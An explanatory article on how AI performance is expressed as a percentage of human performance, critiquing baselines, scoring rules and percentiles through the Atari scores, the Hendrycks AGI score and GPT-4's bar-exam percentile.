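# Measuring AI as a Percentage of Human Performance: Reasoning, Creativity, Emotional Intelligence, Physical Skill and Speed

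## What a percentage of human performance says

Researchers, companies and forecasters often describe what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do as a share of what people can do. UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, has said its robots are 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker. Researchers have scored GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, at 57% of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly the range of abilities of a well-educated adult. In 2015 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that a single program played more than half of 49 video games at over 75% of a professional's level.

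Each of these figures is the AI's result divided by the human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Those people are the reference group. The baseline matters a great deal because machine-learning researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once a system working alone beats it, as Kulveit, Leech and colleagues note in *Position* (2026), which calls for more testing of people and AI working together.

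To check a claim of this kind, a reader needs to know:

- The tasks: which ones, how many, and who chose them. "Coding" is too vague to test, whereas 100 particular programming problems will do.
- The reference group. The general public, educated adults, specialists and world champions give very different denominators.
- The conditions on each side: time, tools, number of attempts, instructions, and pay for the people. For a model this includes the harness, meaning the software, tools and instructions wrapped around it during the test.
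- The rule that turns two results into one number.
- The uncertainty, or how far the number would move with other people, other questions or a second run.

Changing one of these can move the result by a factor of ten or more. For example, DeepMind used a set of Atari games in 2015, and other researchers later changed the denominator.

### The Atari score

The Atari 2600 is a home games console of the late 1970s. DeepMind's program, the deep Q-network or DQN, learned 49 of its games from the screen image and the score alone, with the same settings throughout. Comparing results across games takes some arithmetic. Pong scores run from −21 to 21 and Chopper Command scores up to 999,900, so an average of raw points would reflect Chopper Command and almost nothing else, as Fan (2021) points out in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score,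 which Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, set out like this:

Human-normalised score = 100 × (AI score − floor score) / (human score − floor score)

The floor is the score that chance or a trivial method achieves. For Atari, it was the score of a program pressing buttons at random, so 0% means matching random play and 100% means matching the human tester.

One example is Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The score tables in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) give 1.7 points for random play, 31.8 for the human and 401.2 for DQN. DQN scored 399.5 points more than random play, and the human scored 30.1 more. Dividing 399.5 by 30.1 gives 13.27, or 1,327%.

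Subtracting the random-play score makes little difference in Breakout, where DQN's 401.2 points are already 1,262% of the human's 31.8. It makes a large difference in Video Pinball, where random play scores about 16,257 and the human scored 17,298, so normalisation divides by only 1,041 points. DQN's 42,684 points there are 247% of the human score as a plain ratio and 2,539% after normalisation, largely because the human barely beat random play.

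The percentages also depended on the test conditions. In the original protocol, each game began with a random period of inaction and lasted at most five minutes. *Massively Parallel Methods* added a harder protocol, in which the program took over from 100 positions sampled from a professional's play, with a limit of 30 minutes. The Breakout score fell to 1,149%. In the maze game Tutankham, DQN dropped from 112% of the human score to 16%. In Video Pinball, the human now averaged less than random play, so a percentage made no sense and the paper left the game off its chart.

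According to *Human Learning in Atari*, a 2017 symposium paper by Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, DeepMind's human baseline came from a professional games tester who practised each game for two hours. The baseline is the tester's average score over the next 20 games lasting more than five minutes. The paper also examined whether this was an "expert" level of play. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 to play an unfamiliar game for at least 15 minutes. In three of four games, these novices reached the tester's level within 15 minutes. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because it sets each novice's best score so far against the tester's average. Even so, a level that beginners reached that quickly is a modest standard of expertise.

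*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) uses human world records as the baseline instead of the tester's scores, with records for 58 games taken from a website that tracks them. The Breakout record is 864 points, so the same DQN score of 401.2 falls from 1,327% to 46%. The paper also compares the records with scores from Rainbow, a stronger successor that combines six improvements to DQN. Rainbow's median across the games was about 200% against the tester but 4.2% against the records, and it beat the record in two games.

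Human records are also a biased baseline, because a record is the best game anyone ever submitted, often after hours of continuous play, while a program's score is an average over many games that evaluators usually cut off at 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and got a median of 2.61% of the records with the 30-minute limit and 2.83% without it, so the limit accounts for very little of the gap.

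DeepMind's Agent57 later beat the tester on all 57 games in what had become the standard set, and its developers called it superhuman. Fan judged the word premature, counting at least 35 world records that the leading programs of 2021 had not broken. "Superhuman" was accurate for Agent57 relative to the tester, but not relative to the world records. Agent57's mean score against the records was still 125.92%. A few very high scores can raise the mean above 100% even when a program falls short of most of the records, so Fan advises reporting the mean and the median together.

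### An invented test, scored four ways

The choice of rule causes as much trouble as the choice of people. In an invented example, a test has 100 questions with four options each, so guessing earns 25 on average. A large group of experts averages 70, with a standard deviation of 10 (the typical distance of one expert's score from the average). An AI system scores 85.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
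|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 85 / 70 | 121% of the experts |
| Human-normalised score | (85 − 25) / (70 − 25) | 133% of the experts |
| Errors | 15 wrong against 30 wrong | half the experts' errors |
| Percentile | (85 − 70) / 10 = 1.5 standard deviations above average | about the 93rd percentile of experts |

A percentile is the share of a stated group that the system outperforms, and the last row assumes that expert scores follow a bell curve. Every row is correct, so "a third better than experts" in a press release and "about one expert in fifteen still beats it" from a sceptic would both be true of the same system.

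None of the four results has an error bar yet. With 100 questions, chance alone gives the AI's score of 85 a margin of about 7 points either way, which puts the human-normalised score anywhere from 118% to 149%. The human average can be far more uncertain. If the 70 came from only ten experts, the 95% confidence interval for the true expert average would run from about 63 to 77, and the normalised score from 115% to 159%, even if the AI's score were exact. With three experts, the normalised score could be anywhere from 86% to 298%, so we could not tell from the data whether the AI beats the average expert.

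### Ratios that mean something

The first two rules disagree, although comparing two running times would give only one answer. The standard explanation comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who sorted measurements into four types of scale in 1946. A nominal scale only names things, like blood groups. An ordinal scale ranks them, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, like Celsius temperature. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, like time, weight and distance.

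"Half as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale. Twenty minutes is twice ten minutes, and the ratio is the same in seconds or hours. Temperatures of 20 and 10 degrees Celsius have a ratio of two, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, which do not. Ratios of temperature differences are the same in both units, which is the best argument for subtracting a floor score before dividing.

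Test scores fall short even of that, because their steps are not equal. If the invented test gains 100 easy questions that everybody answers correctly, the experts average 170 out of 200 and the AI scores 185. Nobody's ability has changed, yet the raw ratio falls from 121% to 109% and the human-normalised score from 133% to 113%. The AI still makes half as many errors as the experts, but only because the new questions were easy. If everybody got the 100 new questions wrong instead, the AI would make 115 errors to the experts' 130, or 88% as many. The percentile stays the same in both cases because it is based only on the order of the scores. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on who is in the group.

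Measures of time and output avoid this problem. Throughput is the number of correctly finished units of work per unit of time. If a worker correctly packs 60 boxes an hour and a robot packs 30, the robot has 50% of the worker's throughput, whatever units we use. The claim still needs to specify its tasks, reference group and conditions, in this case which boxes, which worker and how long a shift. Once it does, the percentage is sound.

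Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to give mental abilities a ratio scale as well. They estimate the share of the world's population, p, that would answer a question correctly, and set the question's level at L = −log_B(p), where B is a base estimated separately for each ability. With a base of 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of humanity can answer is at level 1, and one that a hundredth can answer is at level 2. The scale has a true zero, and each step up in base 10 means that a tenth as many people succeed, but level 4 is not "twice as clever" as level 2 in any everyday sense.

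No one has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues start from people who did take tests, such as pupils in international school surveys, and prompt a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of its subgroups, and report low errors for the best version. This is decent evidence for the populations surveyed, but for people no survey reached, the human baseline is a language model's estimate that has not been checked this way.

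### Construct validity, ceilings and contamination

A percentage can have a clear rule, a large reference group and honest error bars, and still mislead because of the test underneath it.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. Romero and colleagues cite research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In early tests, language models scored close to humans. Follow-up work found the apparent skill brittle, which suggested that the models relied on shallow cues in the questions. Their near-human scores on one set of stories therefore did not establish near-human theory of mind. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers to check whether a model's result carries over beyond a single test.

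A ceiling effect occurs when test-takers score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Toromanoff and colleagues found it in Atari games such as Atlantis, where three different programs survived until the 30-minute limit and ended with almost identical scores. When the AI and the humans both score near the maximum, the ratio between their scores is close to 100%. If the experts on the invented test averaged 97 and the AI scored 99, the human-normalised score would be 103%, whether the AI was slightly or vastly better than the experts.

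Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose 40 of the 100 invented questions had leaked onto the internet, and the AI got all 40 right from memory. It got 45 of the other 60 right, or 75%. If the experts found those 60 as hard as the leaked ones, the AI's human-normalised score on them is 111%, and the original 133% partly measured recall.

Atari benchmarks had a similar problem. The emulator responds identically to identical moves, so a program could score well by memorising one good sequence. Researchers countered this with "sticky actions", which make the emulator repeat the program's previous move at random a quarter of the time. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions and a few other stricter rules, its median score relative to the world records fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. Because the other rules changed too,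 memorisation may explain only part of the drop.

### Human baselines in practice

A percentage of human performance depends heavily on its denominator, the human score, but researchers have often put little effort into measuring it. According to Romero and colleagues, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluation in 2025 and found small or convenience samples (whoever was easy to recruit), people and models answering different sets of questions, and no reporting of uncertainty.

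Recent benchmarks still have these faults. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Fifteen models each answered 200 questions three times, and the results include standard deviations. The human baseline is one volunteer, who went through the questions in a single sitting with internet access and one minute per question. One person's results cannot show how much people differ, so a model that beats the volunteer may beat most people or very few.

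*TASE* (2025) tests language models in Chinese, English and Korean against what it calls a "gold-standard" baseline, set by three native speakers per language. The speakers answered 200 items for each task, while the models answered 1,000. The paper justifies the smaller set partly by comparing human accuracy on the 200 items with the best models' accuracy on all 1,000, but that comparison concerns whether people and models differ, not whether the two sets are equally hard. It also reports that accuracy on the sample was close to accuracy on the full set, which is more relevant evidence. Neither check addresses the baseline's reliance on only three people per language.

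Better designs use ordinary methods. For *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark of listening and reasoning about sound, the researchers recruited 24 adults with normal hearing, drew 640 items at random from about 6,000, and shuffled the order for each person. They then recomputed the models' scores on the same 640 items by the same procedure. Twenty-four people is a small group to represent the adult public, but the human and model scores cover the same questions.

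*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, calls for a large sample of people working under the same instructions, response format and access to tools as the AI. Its reference group would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Romero and colleagues want to use the whole world population instead. The choice matters because adults who finished secondary school will outscore humanity as a whole on most written tests, so the same AI will look weaker beside them. Either group can be defended for some purpose, but readers cannot use a baseline that does not specify which humans it covers. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* also warns against treating results from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries as universal.

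Reporting checklists are meant to supply the missing information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for how AI companies describe tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge in the reports they publish alongside their models. McCaslin and colleagues developed it after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and the companies, and they think it would extend easily to other fields. They complain that such reports may describe a model as "above human average" without defining the expertise of the humans being compared.

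Under STREAM, a report with a human baseline should describe the sample and how the evaluators recruited it, give performance statistics, explain how the evaluators elicited that performance, and list any differences between the human test and the AI's. It should also state the uncertainty and number of runs for the AI's results. A company with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another comparison. The standard grades only the reporting, so a company could satisfy the baseline items on the checklist by fully disclosing that it tested a single volunteer for a minute per question. Readers would then know not to rely much on the percentage.

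## The AGI score: general ability as one percentage

GPT-5's 57% comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which proposes measuring general intelligence on a scale from 0 to 100%. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who has written extensively on the theory of intelligence behind the score.

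Matching a well-educated adult is easier than matching an expert, because an AI needs neither a surgeon's training nor the combined knowledge of every graduate. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical abilities such as motor skill and touch, and they do not claim that the score predicts which jobs AI could take over.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The ten abilities in the score come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Psychologists developed it over a century using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose people with large vocabularies also know a lot of history, but are only slightly better than others at rotating shapes in their heads. An analyst would infer that vocabulary and history draw on one ability and that rotating shapes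 draws on another.

The theory has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction (working out a rule from examples). The middle level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), working memory and processing speed. The top level is general intelligence, or g, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. The broad abilities are still distinct. For example, fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life than accumulated knowledge does (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*).

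Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they also cite published criticism of it. Almost all major intelligence tests that a psychologist gives to one person at a time follow the model, explicitly or implicitly.

The AGI score uses the theory's list of abilities but doesn't estimate g as psychologists do, from correlations among many people's results. Instead, Hendrycks and colleagues score each of ten broad abilities out of 10 and add the scores. They give fluid reasoning no extra weight because, although it predicts a person's results on other tests better than most abilities do, that correlation may not hold for machines.

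### How a model earns points

The paper splits each ability into parts and assigns points to each. On-the-spot reasoning, the paper's name for fluid reasoning, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to a rule that changes without warning.

The induction test uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the pattern in a grid of shapes and picks the missing piece. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles, each in a picture version and a version described in words. For each version, they average the model's percentile on the two sets and convert it to points:

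| Average percentile among people | Points for that version |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 0 |
| 50 to just under 90 | 1 |
| 90 or above | 2 |

Suppose a model scores at the 93rd and 91st percentiles on the two sets presented in words, and at the 40th and 52nd on the two presented in pictures. Its averages are 92 and 46, so it earns 2 points for words and none for pictures, for a total of 2 out of 4.

GPT-5 scored 2 out of 4, and it probably earned both points on the version in words. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that the best models beat most people when they read a description of the puzzles but do worse than most people when they see the images. Khoja also co-wrote the definition, which has 33 authors.

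The steps in this table are coarse. A model can climb from the 50th percentile to the 89th without gaining a point, and then double its points by gaining one more percentile. Other parts of the score use different yardsticks:

- Deduction: 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions, which the paper gives as the human level.
- Science: the top mark of 5 on Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school pupils take in university-level subjects, in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. A 5 often means roughly the 80th percentile of test-takers or better. Mastering the third subject adds nothing.
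- Arithmetic: more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The paper gives no human result for comparison.
- Adaptation: fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker has to discover an unstated sorting rule and notice when it changes.

The total counts points earned on tests whose pass marks come from percentiles, average human accuracy and the researchers' judgement. It has no single human score as its denominator, so it is not a human-normalised score like the Atari percentages.

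### GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is out of 10.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
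| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
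| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of the 30 points between the two models. Vision and hearing account for another 10, and GPT-4 scored zero on both. Both models got 4 of 6 points for fluent recall and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. Both got their 3 points for speed from reading, writing and arithmetic.

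Models newer than GPT-5 do not have published scores on this scale. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, so we cannot use it for the AI systems of late 2026.

### What the average hides

The total is a plain average of ten percentages, so a high score in one ability can offset a low score in another. A hypothetical system that scores 90% and 10% on two abilities has the same average as one that scores 50% on both. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total "could be misleading" and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside it. They note that an AI with a 90% total and 0% for long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

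Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter average. It starts from the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores, written as fractions of full marks. At p = 1 the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. For the invented system with scores of 90% and 10%, the three averages are 50%, 30% and 18%. For the system with 50% on both, all three are 50%.

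Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1. A zero would wipe out the stricter averages entirely, so Fourati replaces every zero with 0.000001. For GPT-5 the geometric mean is then:

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0.15

Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure Hendrycks and colleagues now give. The last column below shows the same formulas applied to the ten scores in the table above.

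| Average | Fourati's result for GPT-5 | From the current scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 58% | 57% |
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 49% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 16% | 15% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence-based (average over p from −1 to 1) | 24% | 23% |

GPT-5's score falls from 57% to 23% without any change in what it can do. By Fourati's calculation, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%.

Almost all of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero for long-term memory storage. The geometric mean of the other nine abilities is 58%, close to their ordinary average of 63%. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and the same on everything else. Its ordinary average would be 60%, only 3 points higher, but its coherence-based score would rise from 23% to about 54%.

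The size of the drop also depends on the number used in place of zero. If it were 0.01 (1% of full marks) instead of 0.000001, GPT-5's coherence-based score would be about 36%. Nothing in psychology or computer science settles which value is right. A model that scores zero on this test missed every pass mark, but it may still have some ability.

Fourati supports the stricter measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because the two tests have different questions and scoring and there is no reason to expect their percentages to match.

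Fourati is right that a system that completely lacks one ability is less general than its average suggests. But the 23% mostly reflects how the formula treats one score of zero, so it is no more natural than the 57% as a measure of distance to AGI.

### Is 57% "57% of the way"?

Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". That description is accurate only if the ten abilities matter equally and each point represents a similar amount of progress.

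Changing only the weights can change the total score a lot. GPT-5 earned 36 of 40 points, or 90%, on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and 21 of 60, or 35%, on the other six abilities. The equal weights give the first group 40% of the total. GPT-5 would score 68% if that group counted for 60%, and 46% if it counted for 20%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

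The points also represent unequal amounts of ability, since some require passing a spelling test and others require a memory that lasts for weeks. Although the scale has a zero, it is not a ratio scale, so GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean it is twice as intelligent as GPT-4, which scored 27%. Each ability is also capped at 10 points. A model gets full marks in mathematics if it can solve school competition problems in algebra and geometry, along with undergraduate problems in probability and calculus, and it gets no more for also proving new theorems.

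Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to deliver 33 of the missing 43 points, through better vision, hearing, speed and factual accuracy. The other 10 are for long-term memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Current models do not change after training, so they start each new session with nothing learned from the last. If Khoja and Hiscott are right, the 10 points for memory could take longer than the other 33 together, or arrive suddenly.

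Khoja puts a 50% chance on a company releasing a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and has since written that newer models increased his confidence. The 95% threshold avoids much of the averaging problem, because a model above it has lost fewer than 5 points in total and so must have more than 5 out of 10 in every ability. A model that scores 57%, or even 90%, could still have a zero in one ability.

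### Who scores 100%?

Hendrycks and colleagues did not give the full set of tests to any group of people, so we do not know what a well-educated adult would score, though it would probably be well below 100%. On Raven's matrices, full marks require the 90th percentile, which nine in ten people in the comparison population do not reach. A person in the middle of that population would get 2 of the 4 points for induction, and someone slightly below the middle would get none. Few adults could get top marks on two Advanced Placement science exams without studying again.

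The paper partly acknowledges this by describing 100% as the score of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, not of someone who merely has a university degree. That target is defensible, but the headline definition suggests an easier one. If typical graduates scored 80%, for example, GPT-5's 57% would be 71% of their level, and the gap to "matching a well-educated adult" would be 23 points instead of 43. Testing a few hundred graduates would show how they actually score. Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal for measuring progress toward AGI does call for testing people on the same tasks as AI.

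The tests also favour a particular kind of educated adult. They are in English, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are not culturally neutral. The history and science points depend on American exams, and the paper describes its culture examples as centred on the United States.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, takes a kinder view of the reference group. The paper borrows a method from design science, which studies how to build and evaluate useful tools, and applies it to definitions of AGI. It rates five types of definition as high, partial or low on five questions:

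- Can people turn the definition into a test with an agreed result?
- Does it require breadth?
- Is it clear about whether an AI must act on its own initiative?
- Does it specify who or what the AI has to match?
- Does the standard stay stable over time?

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues scored "high" on testing, breadth and the reference group, and "partial" on the other two. No definition did better on all five. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and says independent raters still need to repeat it.

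The "high" rating for the reference group seems generous. "Well-educated adult" is specific enough, but the pass marks come from several other groups, including school pupils who chose to sit an exam and the people who happened to take each benchmark.

Aguilera Briones is more persuasive on why the choice of definition matters. Some people argue that AI has already reached AGI because it beats educated adults at many tasks. They could be right if the definition only requires better results on a chosen set of tasks. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also compares AI with educated adults but requires the whole range of abilities, and GPT-5 falls short of it.

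### Does answering when asked count?

Every test in the score gives the model a task, but people also decide which tasks are worth doing. Aguilera Briones gives only a "partial" on initiative because Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether success on request is enough. *a bad definition of agi*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Its author asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to restructure some code. The model followed the instructions exactly but made the code more confusing, and when asked, it said the change had not been a good idea. A model could have this weakness and still do well on most of the score.

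The same post objects to the rules about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues do not count "capability contortions", their term for workarounds in which a model uses one strength to cover for a weakness. Examples include keeping a long record of past conversations in working memory instead of learning from them, and looking up facts with a search engine to avoid hallucinations. Yet they tested GPT-5 in a mode that sometimes writes out its reasoning before it answers, which uses skill in writing to make up for weaker logic. The post's objection is that if written reasoning is fair, it is unclear why external memory is not.

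Hendrycks and colleagues exclude the memory workarounds because very long records take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and do not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They also consider retrieving facts from a database no substitute for learning. These are good reasons to doubt that the workarounds equal human memory, but weaker reasons for a score of exactly zero, because a system that remembers a user's preferences through a stored file does have some useful memory. That zero accounts for most of the fall from 57% to 23% in Fourati's measure, so the rule about tools matters more there than in the original score.

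A broader objection is that tests designed for people may measure something else in machines. Aguilera Briones argues that the century of research supporting these tests in humans shows that evaluators can apply them consistently, but not that a given score means the same thing for an AI. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing different families of models. It cites research in which models' rankings on human psychological questionnaires did not predict their rankings in behaviour, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Tests of ability may transfer to AI better than tests of attitudes, but that needs separate evidence.

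*When benchmark inferences do not compose* also cites Krakauer's 2026 analysis of whether models have anything like g. On four benchmarks, a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores in 2023–2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. Four benchmarks is a small set, but the result supports Hendrycks and colleagues' caution about assuming that human correlations hold for AI. It also makes a single total harder to interpret, because models with the same total may be good at increasingly different things.

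Khoja and Hiscott's best defence of the score is that people who disagree about when AGI will arrive often mean different things by it, and a testable definition lets them compare forecasts. Critics can also replace the parts they dislike. For example, someone who thinks external memory should count could run the memory tests with it switched on and report both totals. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and they expect other people to grade models themselves and publish their own estimates. They also recommend rephrasing questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. However, outsiders can't repeat the part of the test that uses Raven's puzzles, because the puzzles are kept private to protect them from contamination.

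## The percentile: ranking AI within a human population

In the AGI score, a high percentile on Raven's puzzles earns a model points. People more often quote the percentile itself. The best-known example dates from March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulation of the bar exam, the test US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure.

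A percentile depends on who is in the comparison group. GPT-4's bar exam score, for example, puts it at the 90th percentile of one group of candidates and the 45th of another.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam, used by many states, has 400 points, half from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two longer practical tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270, so the model passed comfortably. But the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10%.

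In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the source of the model's percentile. A footnote in an early draft of the paper on the simulated exam mentioned a percentile chart available online. The most prominent such charts come from Illinois, and the February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters score lower, so the median score in Illinois is about 264 in February, compared with about 282 in July. On the latest July chart that Martínez could find, GPT-4 ranks at about the 68th percentile.

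About 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeaters, so Martínez estimated how first-time takers alone would score. Their average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. The examiners scale the written half to match, so Martínez assumed the same average there, for a total of 287.6. The spread of scores comes from the pass rate:

σ = (x − μ) / z

Here μ is the average, x is the pass mark, and z is the number of standard deviations between them, calculated from the share of candidates who failed. Using New York's pass mark and pass rate, Martínez got a standard deviation of roughly 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is about 10 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

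Martínez then removed everyone who scored below 270, to compare GPT-4 with people who could become lawyers. Out of every 100 first-time takers, 31 score below 270 and 69 pass. GPT-4 scores higher than 62 of the 100, including all 31 who fail, so it scores higher than 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple-choice half | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
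| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract lists the whole-exam score at the 48th percentile of the last group, but its results list it at the 45th, which matches the arithmetic above. A score of 300 is at the 48th percentile.

GPT-4's percentile falls most on the written half because its score of 140 is only 5 points above half the pass mark, and few people who pass score lower. Martínez considers this half closer to lawyers' daily work. If so, "15th percentile of new lawyers" describes GPT-4's legal ability better than "top 10%."

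The marking of the essays was also unusual. Official markers are trained, follow a detailed guide for each question, and start by marking the same 30 essays to align their standards. The researchers who ran the simulated exam marked GPT-4's essays themselves, comparing them with "representative good answers" that Maryland publishes without their scores. They also sent blinded samples to independent lawyers, who gave the same marks or higher. Martínez calculates that if official markers had given 9 points fewer, GPT-4's written work would be at the 24th percentile of first-time takers instead of the 42nd. GPT-4 would still have passed the exam.

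The wording of the prompt also affects the percentile. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half with the original prompts, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost exactly the original result. It got 70.9% (64th percentile of first-time takers) with a bare request to answer the question, and 79.5% (87th percentile) when the prompt included sample questions and explained answers. Anyone quoting a percentile for this exam therefore needs to give the prompt as well as the comparison group.

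The re-analysis also has weaknesses. The last row of the table leaves out lawyers who passed on a second or third attempt, and because repeaters score lower, including them would probably raise GPT-4's percentile. Martínez also treats anyone with a written score below 135 as having failed, although strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays. He admits that this assumption is implausible but argues that the errors balance out across the two halves. The errors may not balance out, and the 15th percentile is probably a little low. The researchers who ran the original test reject the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

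Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez on two possible comparison groups, first-time takers in general or, if the percentile is supposed to describe a lawyer, people who passed. Both are reasonable, but using February test takers is hard to defend for either purpose.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

OpenAI took its percentile from an available chart. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026) instead proposes choosing the comparison group first and then testing it. Evaluators would give an AI system and a representative sample of adults with a secondary education the same tasks and tools, then report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties.

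| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring the rest |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking |
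| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses, switching approach |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular fields |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding well |

Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on the other eight. Response speed and creativity are outside the ten, although the researchers want evaluators to measure speed separately. Unlike the AGI score, the proposal does not add the ten results together, so the results would show if a system had excellent reasoning but poor memory.

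Each task should isolate one faculty, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. The questions should be private, so that they don't end up in the AI's training data, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines.

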